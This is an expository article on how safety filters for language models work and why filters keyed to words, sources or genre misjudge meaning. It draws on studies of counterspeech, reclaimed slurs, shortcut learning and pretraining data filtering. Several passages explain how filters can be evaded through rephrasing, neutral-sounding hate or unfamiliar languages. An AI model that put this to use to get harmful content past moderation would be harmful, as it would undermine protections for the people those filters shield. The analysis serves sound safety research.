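# Why safety filters keyed to surface categories miss harmful meaning

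## What safety filters do and how they are scored

A safety filter is an automatic rule or model that checks a text for possible harm and decides whether to keep it, block it or send it for review. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these filters on the text a model learns from and on the messages between the finished model and its users. Some filters are simply lists of forbidden words. Others are language models that take a written policy and a text and produce a judgement with reasons.

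A text's words, source, genre, date and tone are easy to identify without understanding what the text means, and each correlates with harm to some extent. But the harm lies in what the text says, does or teaches in its context. A filter that relies on these surface features will therefore pass some harmful text that lacks the ones associated with harm, and block some harmless text that has them.

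### Where filters sit

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it copied from the web. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes how developers prepare that text. They collect sources, remove malformed and duplicate documents, select for quality, and decide how often each source should appear. The Nvidia corpus held more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for people to read, so the team used trained classifiers to label the web pages for toxicity, quality, subject and type of writing. Safety filtering is part of the same preparation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent model, describes filtering out sexual content and removing personal data,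 and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that comes after pretraining. It uses a smaller, chosen set of examples to shape how the model answers and what it refuses. Developers filter these examples too, for instance to remove child sexual abuse material or private information.

Once the model is in use, an input filter checks the user's request and an output classifier checks the model's reply. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of AI researchers and practitioners, calls these live filters "online" and the ones that clean datasets "offline". It identifies the main difference as latency, the delay that a filter adds. Because a user is waiting for the answer, a developer might run a guard model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers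 inside a model) on live traffic and a slower one with 27 billion on stored data.

A filter's mistakes also have different consequences for pretraining data and for user requests. Removing a harmless page from pretraining loses one page among hundreds of millions, while blocking a harmless request denies a person help. But a harmful page that gets through becomes part of what the model learned, and the developer cannot easily remove it.

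### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which can contain words or web addresses. A word list flags any document that contains a listed term, or enough of them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) flagged pretraining documents that contained at least two of 6,178 biological terms. A list of web addresses doesn't require the text, and developers commonly apply such lists before they extract any from the pages. *From Data to Device* (2026), an account of building a small German-language model, used a public list of sites in categories such as adult content, phishing and fake news.

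A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a list. People or another model label texts as harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the classifier to match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Bangla that can refuse a request, send it to review, or allow it. The filter refuses a request if the score for "unsafe" is 0.43 or higher. Otherwise, it sends the request to review if no category has more than 55% of the probability, and it allows everything else.

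The labellers usually work from a written policy, but a classifier of this kind is never given that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to learn it indirectly, from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the two groups also differ in a way unrelated to the policy, nothing in training prevents the classifier from relying on that difference.

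Guard models are language models that developers have trained further to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a well-known family of them. A guard model takes in the whole text and typically outputs a verdict a few tokens long, though some versions output several hundred words of reasoning first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the text and a policy as input, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

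An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are numbers the model computes when it handles a request, with a long list of them for every token at every layer. In the simplest version, used as a baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token and averages over the tokens. If the final score exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes the probe as "riding the model's own forward pass", because the protected model has to compute its activations anyway to answer.

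### What filters cost, and why cheap ones come first

Looking up words or addresses takes almost no time. Guard models take longer, and how much longer depends heavily on how much they write. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds per verdict for a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters, 62 for one with 12 billion, and 792 for an 8-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026), with only 0.3 billion parameters, rivalled guards many times its size at up to 16.6 times lower latency.

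For live traffic, a filter's computing needs are best compared with those of the model it protects. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, gives illustrative figures because the real ones are confidential. A separate classifier needs between 0.6% and 25% of the main model's computing, depending on its size, while a probe needs about 0.1%. Other estimates of the gap are larger. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that their probes need less than 1/10,000 of the computing of a language model doing the same job. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), puts the figure at about one millionth. At the high end, OpenAI has in some launches devoted as much as 16% of total computing to models that reason about safety.

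These differences explain why developers chain filters together, with a cheap one in front. The cost of a two-stage chain is

cost of stage one + (share of traffic passed on × cost of stage two).

Suppose a probe that uses 0.1% as much computing as the main model passes a tenth of all traffic to the largest separate classifier, which uses 25%. Together they use 0.1 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.6% of the main model's computing, about a tenth of what the classifier would use if it checked all traffic. Anthropic's production system has also moved to a two-stage design. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design helped reduce the added computing from 23.7% to about 1%.

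Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first stage in such a chain can tolerate a high rate of false alarms, because a flag there only sends the exchange to a better classifier and does not refuse the user anything. In one version of their system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to decide which requests go to a language model. A very low probe score lets the request through, a very high one blocks it, and only requests with scores in between go to the language model. This combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

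If the first stage misses harmful text, the second stage cannot correct the error, because it never examines what the first stage lets through. In the pretraining filter of O'Brien and colleagues, about 92% of documents passed based on the word list alone. When the first stage is a word list, a surface category therefore determines whether most of the text passes, however good the second-stage classifier is.

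### Counting the mistakes

A filter can flag something harmless or miss something harmful, and no single number measures both errors. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. *TRACE* (2026), which sets out a test for guard models, also uses the false-negative rate, the share of harmful items missed, which equals 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

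Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly when harm is rare. In an invented example, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 950 of the harmful documents and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged documents are harmful, so precision is about 9%, even though the filter is right about 99% of harmless documents.

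In general, if *p* is the share of items that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

The same invented filter would have a precision of 99% on a collection in which half the documents were harmful, because precision depends on the mix of documents as well as on the filter. Test sets for guard models tend to contain a large share of harmful examples, so their precision figures do not carry over to real traffic. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 95.0% precision, 95.5% recall and a 4.0% false-positive rate on XSTest, a public set of test prompts. Those figures imply that about 44% of the prompts are harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would be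 about 2%.

The other two rates might not stay the same. A false-positive rate depends on which harmless items are counted. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their main experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that looked like attacks. A single overall rate can hide a difference that large, and most of the mistakes affect people who ask these cybersecurity questions.

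### Moving the threshold

If a filter gives scores, its developer can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more content, both harmful and harmless, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together. Raising it reduces both. The table continues the example with invented rates for a low and a high threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Precision |
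|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | about 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | about 44% |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches 40 more harmful documents but also flags almost 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged items. It may well be worthwhile for pretraining text, and O'Brien and colleagues set one of their thresholds as low as 0.0105 because they preferred to over-filter. The filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* has a second setting, with a refusal threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.43, for uses where recall matters more.

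On live traffic, avoiding false alarms usually takes priority over catching every attack. When Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, on the grounds that real attacks are very rare. But keeping false alarms low greatly reduces recall. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of such cases, and the best language model they tried caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used on their own where a false alarm directly affects a user. A probe used as the first stage of a chain could run at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% and catch far more cases.

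Changing the threshold can't fix some mistakes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to kill a frozen process, which in computing means forcing a program to stop. The question is harmless, but a word list that includes "kill" flags it. A classifier may do the same if "kill" appeared mostly in the harmful examples it was trained on. The developer could raise the threshold until the question gets through, but if the score depends only on that word, a real threat that uses it gets the same score and gets through too.

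## The difference between a surface category and a harmful meaning

If a harmful text and a harmless one share every feature a filter checks, the filter will treat them the same way and get one of them wrong. This is true of a word list that blocks a question about killing a frozen process, and of much more elaborate filters.

Let *x* be a text, and let *s*(*x*) be all the surface categories a filter uses, meaning the features it can detect in *x* without understanding it. If the filter is a word list, *s*(*x*) records only which listed words occur in *x*, so a death threat and a crime report can have the same *s*(*x*).

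Let *H*(*x*, *c*) equal 1 if text *x* has a harmful meaning in context *c*, and 0 otherwise. The context is whatever outside the text determines its meaning, such as the question it answers or the relationship between writer and reader. *H* also depends on a policy, because someone has to decide what counts as harm.

Researchers disagree about whether *c* belongs in the definition. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records a consensus that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) accepts this for actions, such as deleting a user's account, but treats the harm of a text as depending only on the text: "The same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked". That is plausible for working instructions for a weapon, but much less so for a slur, which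 can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting between friends.

Harm depends on the whole text and its context, but *s*(*x*) keeps only a small part of the text. A filter can therefore make mistakes because it discards information in the text or because the text never contained the information it needs. Closer reading helps only with the discarded information. Otherwise, someone has to give the filter the context, and *Owner-Harm* (2026) offers a proof that a classifier without it must miss some harm to the owner of an AI agent.

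### The least possible error

Suppose we sort all texts into groups, so that every text in a group has the same feature value *v*. Let *P*(*v*) be the share of all texts that fall in the group, and *p* the share of the group that is harmful. A rule that uses only *s*(*x*) has to give the whole group one verdict. If it flags the group, it is wrong about the harmless share, 1 − *p*. If it passes the group, it is wrong about the harmful share, *p*. The better choice leaves the smaller of the two, so the least possible error is

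the sum over all values *v* of *P*(*v*) × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

In an invented set of 1,000 messages that all contain the word "kill", 300 are threats and 700 are news reports, medical texts or quotations. A filter that checks only for that word treats them as a single group, in which the proportion of threats is *p* = 0.3. Flagging every message makes 700 mistakes, and passing every message makes 300. Flagging some at random makes more than 300 on average, because each flagged message is more likely to be harmless than harmful. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 30%, which the filter reaches by passing every message, including all 300 threats.

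A developer may care more about one kind of mistake than the other. If a missed threat counts as three times as bad as a false alarm, the 300 threats missed by passing everything are as bad as 900 false alarms. Flagging everything produces only 700 false alarms, so it becomes the better rule. Changing the weights can change who bears the mistakes, but it can't eliminate them.

More features can lower the least possible error. Suppose the filter also checks for quotation marks, and that 500 of the messages have them, of which only 20 are threats. The other 500 contain 280 threats and 220 harmless messages. If the filter passes the messages with quotation marks and flags the rest, it makes 20 + 220 = 240 mistakes, down from 300. Adding a feature never raises the least possible error. If *s*(*x*) recorded every detail of the text, the only errors left would come from identical texts that are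 harmful in one context and harmless in another.

The formula describes the best possible rule based on those features. A real filter has to estimate each *p* from examples, so it will usually do worse.

### Five ways meaning and surface part

The argument needs only two texts with the same features and different harm. Such pairs arise in several ways, which call for different remedies.

| How meaning and surface part | Invented example |
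|---|---|
| The same words perform another act | A threat, and a court report that quotes it |
| Other words perform the same act | A crude insult to a group, and a courteous essay arguing that the group should have no rights |
| Context outside the text fixes the meaning | "She gets home at six", sent to a babysitter or to a stalker |
| The meaning is spread over several texts | A guest's allergy on one page, a dish's ingredients on another, and the seating plan on a third |
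| The filter cannot read the form | A request in a language that the protected model knows and the filter does not |

When someone expresses a harmful meaning in different words, the text has the same features as harmless writing, so the filter passes it. A babysitter and a stalker can send the same message, so even a perfect reader who saw only the text would have to guess whether it was harmful.

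*SEAM* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a computer, gives a formal condition for harm spread over several texts. The condition holds when the user's instruction and each screen the agent encounters are harmless on their own, but carrying out the instruction is harmful given all the screens together. A filter that checks one screen at a time can classify every screen correctly and still miss the harm.

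### Quotation and counterspeech

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", and someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. The distinction matters for filters because replies that oppose abuse, which researchers call counterspeech, often have to repeat it.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created an early systematic test, *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flagged people for quoting abuse to condemn it. From the review and interviews, the team built 29 tests with 3,728 short English messages. Eighteen tests contain hateful messages, and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them. The team wrote the harmless messages by changing as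 little as possible in a hateful one, for instance "hate" to "love". They kept a message only if at least four of five annotators agreed with its intended label.

They then tested two versions of BERT, a small language model by today's standards, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets. They also tested two commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of messages each system classified correctly.

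| Messages | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Hateful, with profanity | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless, with profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless, hateful phrase negated | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless, counterspeech quoting hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
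| Harmless, reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective caught nearly nine in ten hateful messages but wrongly flagged 84% of the counterspeech that quoted hate and almost every sentence of the form "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja made far fewer mistakes on these harmless messages, but only because it flagged so little overall, and it missed 91% of the hateful ones. However, three of the systems could tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing quite well, so they had learned to discount some words and not others.

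HateCheck could not show whether these systems failed to recognise a quotation or recognised it and flagged it anyway. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested recognition and flagging separately. They paired statements containing hate speech or misinformation with replies to them. First they asked language models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4, the most accurate model, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. Then they asked whether each text was itself hateful or misinformative, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% and 10% of the replies, respectively.

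GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag a reply when it had mistaken mention for use. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of those replies, compared with 4.5% of the ones it had correctly recognised as mention. In the misinformation set, it wrongly flagged 25% of replies with quotation marks, the conventional sign of mention, but only about 10% of those without. This may be because people put the harshest language in quotes.

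When Gligorić's team explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step, false alarms on replies to hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. They also warn that a writer can use quotation to hide what they mean. A filter that learned to pass anything in the form of a quotation would still be relying on a surface category.

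Models have improved a lot since then, but unevenly. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three open models under various definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 misjudged 94% of the counterspeech that quotes hate, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. In September 2026, Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* ran the same tests on four newer models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless messages, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Perspective's balanced accuracy in the original test works out at about 69%.

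These scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability, since HateCheck has been public for years and its messages could be in their training data. Still, a word-matching rule could not produce such scores, and the results from 2020 are out of date as a description of filters.

Among the remaining errors, MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 counterspeech messages that quote hate, though its stated reasons often acknowledged the quotation. One reason given was that the text repeated a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". The model apparently recognised the quotation but applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. A difference in policy also explains most of the 26 messages that all four models got wrong. Twenty-four were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, which HateCheck counts as harmless because it covers only hatred of protected groups.

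Another error is harder to defend as a difference in policy. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. So a model can explain its verdicts in terms of meaning and still apply a different standard when one word changes.

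### Reclaimed slurs and irony

The text of counterspeech usually shows that the words are a quotation, but a post may not show that a slur is reclaimed, meaning that members of a group have taken the word over from their abusers. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had labelled each post.

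The systems agreed with the community's majority labels little more often than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not posts.

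Most of these models are a generation or more older than the ones Wang and Song tested, so newer ones might do better, but only up to a point. The annotators were asked to suppose that each post's author belonged to the group, and a post of a dozen words often gives no sign of whether that is true. Definitions can't supply that information either. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma, another guard model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its scores fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

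There are fewer good measurements of irony, partly because people disagree about the right answers. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck for this reason, and one of their interviewees called it a value judgement. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) lists sarcasm among the forms of abuse that a filter can detect only with context. The closest recent evidence concerns implicit hate, which a writer conveys without stating it openly. In *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, implicit hate makes up 7% of the hateful texts but about 31% of those that a specially trained Llama 3 missed. For GPT-5 the figure was about 22%, but GPT-5 also flagged neutral metaphors as hate. It flagged figurative language more readily in general, which does not show that it understood it better.

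### Why a trained classifier can be as superficial as a word list

Nobody programmed BERT or Perspective to flag particular words. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains how a classifier can learn such a rule on its own. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data of a different kind.

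In one demonstration, researchers train a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers move the shapes around, it does no better than random guessing, because it learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Sorting by position and sorting by shape both fitted the training pictures perfectly, so nothing in those pictures favoured shape, the rule the researchers wanted.

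The same thing happened with a classifier for pneumonia. It did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in some cases from a metal token visible in the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held out from the same collection as its training data. This cannot expose a shortcut, because the held-out examples contain the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger collections do not solve the problem, because they still contain systematic biases.

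Hate-speech classifiers show signs of the same behaviour. Roughly as a word list would, one of the BERT models in HateCheck labelled as hateful every harmless use of three reclaimed slurs, but correctly classified 17 of 19 harmless uses of a fourth and all 15 of a fifth. Röttger and colleagues caution that their tests reveal the cause only indirectly. But the two BERT models had the same design and failed on different messages, which points to their training data as the cause.

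A good way to catch a classifier using a shortcut is to test it on examples that share a surface feature but differ in meaning. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) does this for memes, images with captions. For example, the caption "love the way you smell today" is friendly over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. For hateful memes, annotators looked for a replacement picture or caption, called a "benign confounder", that would make the meme harmless. A classifier that uses only the caption must label the roses meme and the skunk meme the same way, so it gets at most one right.

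The finished set had 10,000 memes. Half of the test memes were hateful, and 40% were harmless confounders. Classifiers that saw only the pictures reached about 53% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one that saw only the captions reached 63%. The best model that combined the two reached 69%, and trained people reached 85%. Combining picture and caption therefore helped less than might be expected, and the answers were not always clear even to people. Researchers still use the set. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes one of its pairs, in which the word "blast" suggests an explosion when the picture shows a man in traditional dress and a good time when it shows friends at a party.

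### Is correlation good enough?

All the tests so far use examples that researchers chose because they were hard. A critic can fairly reply that ordinary traffic is mostly easy. If *p* in the formula is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every feature value, the least possible error is small, and a filter can do a decent job using those features alone.

Good evidence supports this side. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) compared how people labelled online comments with and without the preceding conversation. Context made a difference in only 5.2% of the comments in one dataset, and giving it to classifiers did not measurably improve them. More recently, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) audited Twitter using 540,000 labelled tweets from a single day. Ranking the tweets by a classifier's score put about half of the hateful ones in the top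 3.2%, which saves human reviewers a great deal of work.

But good ranking is not enough for a filter that removes tweets without human review. Only about 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, so roughly one in 22 of the top-ranked 3.2% would be hateful. No classifier in the audit combined high precision with high recall, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Many of the false alarms were merely offensive tweets, and others quoted or mentioned hate. The critic is therefore right about sorting tweets for review but wrong about removing them automatically.

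The 5.2% figure comes from a random sample of comments. The study notes that context may matter more in sarcastic conversations or where people discuss groups that are frequent targets of abuse. An average over all traffic is a poor guide to the error rate for the people in those conversations.

A more basic problem is that a correlation holds only for a particular mix of texts. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training messages with a certain word are threats. A classifier that learns to flag the word misclassifies 5% of these messages. On a medical forum where only 50 of 1,000 such messages are threats, it misclassifies 95% of them. Leaving the word unflagged would reduce the forum error to 5%, but the classifier learned to flag it.

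*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared hate-speech classifiers on three kinds of text. Average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on a random sample of one day's tweets. Part of this drop occurs because average precision depends on how common hate is. Random scores would get about 69% on the English HateCheck and under 1% on the tweets. There is better evidence that the relationship between surface category and harmful meaning had changed. Classifiers did better where the groups attacked in real tweets more closely matched those in the research datasets (a correlation of 0.76 across 12 languages and countries), while the number of labelled examples had no significant effect.

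The mix also changes when writers avoid the features a filter looks for. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested this with 4,745 texts that keep a hostile position towards a group but argue for it in neutral language, with appeals to values such as public safety. Hate-speech classifiers, general language models and guard models all did worse on these texts than on open hate. Detection improved significantly when the researchers supplied the unstated steps of the argument, which suggests that the systems had trouble drawing the conclusion a reader would.

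When people who write threats avoid a flagged word, the filter misses more threats and a larger share of what it flags is harmless. In the example of 1,000 messages with the word "kill", suppose that the writers of 200 of the 300 threats learn to phrase them differently. The journalists, doctors and people quoting threats have no reason to change their wording. The filter now flags 100 threats and 700 harmless messages, so its precision falls from 30% to 12.5%, and the other 200 threats get through.

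## Removing training data by keyword and by source

Pretraining data is a comparatively easy case for a word list because most people who write web pages aren't trying to avoid flagged words, as someone who writes threats might. Developers have used such lists on pretraining data for years. A well-known example is C4, a collection of web text that Google researchers built to train a language model called T5 and described in 2020. They removed text that contained even one word from a public list of "bad words" from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. The list includes "sex", so the filter could remove a page of medical advice as well as pornography.

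According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026), Dodge and colleagues documented C4 in 2021 and found that its filtering was associated with a loss of words that name groups vulnerable to discrimination. This would be expected if a word for a sexual minority, for example, appears both in pornography and in ordinary writing by and about the people it names.

Address blocklists filter pages only by the site they come from, so ambiguous words don't affect them. The developers of the Falcon models used one to build their dataset, RefinedWeb, compiling the list partly by hand and partly by program. Such a list removes every page of a blocked pornography site, whatever its wording, and keeps a hospital's page on sexual health. But because it treats all pages on a site the same way, it also removes health advice on a blocked adult site and keeps an abusive comment under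 a news article. It also misses harmful sites that nobody has listed yet.

Developers have also used sources to decide what to keep. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books without any check for harmful text. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise text resembling trusted sources such as these, and removed web pages that were too different. None of these methods targets harm directly, but developers might hope that trusted or well-written sources contain less of it.

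### Who the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and the datasets behind them. They identified eight approaches to filtering harmful pretraining text, from trusted sources and word lists to toxicity classifiers and unspecified safety policies. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such filtering. C4's developers released both a filtered and an unfiltered version, but most later developers described their filters in only a sentence or two and released no code, so outsiders can't check what those filters removed.

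To see whose mentions filters remove most, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample had about 103,000 English documents. A program matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people that records their gender and origin, and found about 128,000 mentions in each sample. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

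| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list: Shutterstock | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Word list: Hatebase | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Classifier: Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Classifier: FastText | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Classifier: profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
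| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering out harm makes vulnerable groups even less visible in the data. Their results support this for women, since both word lists and two of the three classifiers removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The results don't show a consistent disadvantage for people of post-colonial origin. The Shutterstock list removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender.

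The count also doesn't show how many removals were mistakes, because nobody judged whether the removed sentences were harmful. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing this material is not necessarily bad. They count a sentence from an interview with a performer the same as a sentence advertising a film.

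The words that triggered the lists suggest that many removals were mistakes. Two of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, which researchers had drawn up to detect hate speech, were "married to" and "of white". One of the top five for the Shutterstock list was "dick". Some of those matches may have been the man's name, since the experiment covered only sentences that mention people.

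Different filters also removed different text. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, although both are supposed to detect offensive language. A developer who picks one is therefore choosing which kinds of harm to remove, probably without knowing it.

The two similarity filters did worst. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the word lists or classifiers had flagged as harmful. The one trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore raised the proportion of flagged text in the data. The flags are unreliable, but the result does not support the hope that text resembling a trusted source will be safer.

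### A word list for dangerous biology

These filters were aimed at offensive text. In *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026), O'Brien and colleagues had the narrower aim of stopping a model from learning a particular body of facts. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers can't rely on input filters or output classifiers for these models, because whoever downloads one can run it without them. Teaching a model facts it never learned is harder than bypassing those safeguards.

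The team used WMDP-Bio rather than real weapons knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. It comes with two collections of scientific papers, one of 24,453 on the same subjects and one of 66,360 on general biology.

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of 6,178 terms from the first collection. They used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to search 15,231 of the papers for scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. The model then checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The team compared how often each term appeared in the two collections and dropped those too common in general biology. The list still included broad terms such as "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

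A document with at least two listed terms goes to a semantic filter, a version of the language model ModernBERT that the team trained on 198,184 documents, mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The filter reads long documents in pieces and removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold. Preparing this second stage and running it on all the training data added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

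The list flagged 8.4% of about 410 million pretraining documents. The team also filtered the data for a shorter final stage of training, which contained more science and more questions with answers. The list flagged 9.4% of these documents, and the classifier confirmed about half of those, or 5.0% of all final-stage documents. The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered in different ways.

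### What the list's 98% recall measures

The team tested the list on two labelled sets of documents. On the set of papers and rewritten papers, the list had 98.0% recall and 58.3% precision. When they added web documents, recall was 98.2% and precision was 44.0%. They concluded that the filter was probably removing the vast majority of relevant documents.

The recall figure doesn't support that conclusion for the web. Llama 3.3 had labelled about 75,000 web documents, but the team had selected them all from documents the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Including them would produce the small rise in recall. If the list missed 2.0% of the 9,782 relevant papers and rewrites in the test set, it missed about 194. Adding 1,027 relevant web documents, all of them caught, brings the total to 10,809 and the recall to 98.2%.

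So the 98% is a good measure of how well the list recognises new papers from the collection that supplied its terms. It doesn't measure how often a web page, such as a lecture transcript or a forum post, conveys the same knowledge in words not on the list. The rewritten papers, some written as lectures or articles, only partly test this, because a rewrite of a technical paper tends to keep its terms.

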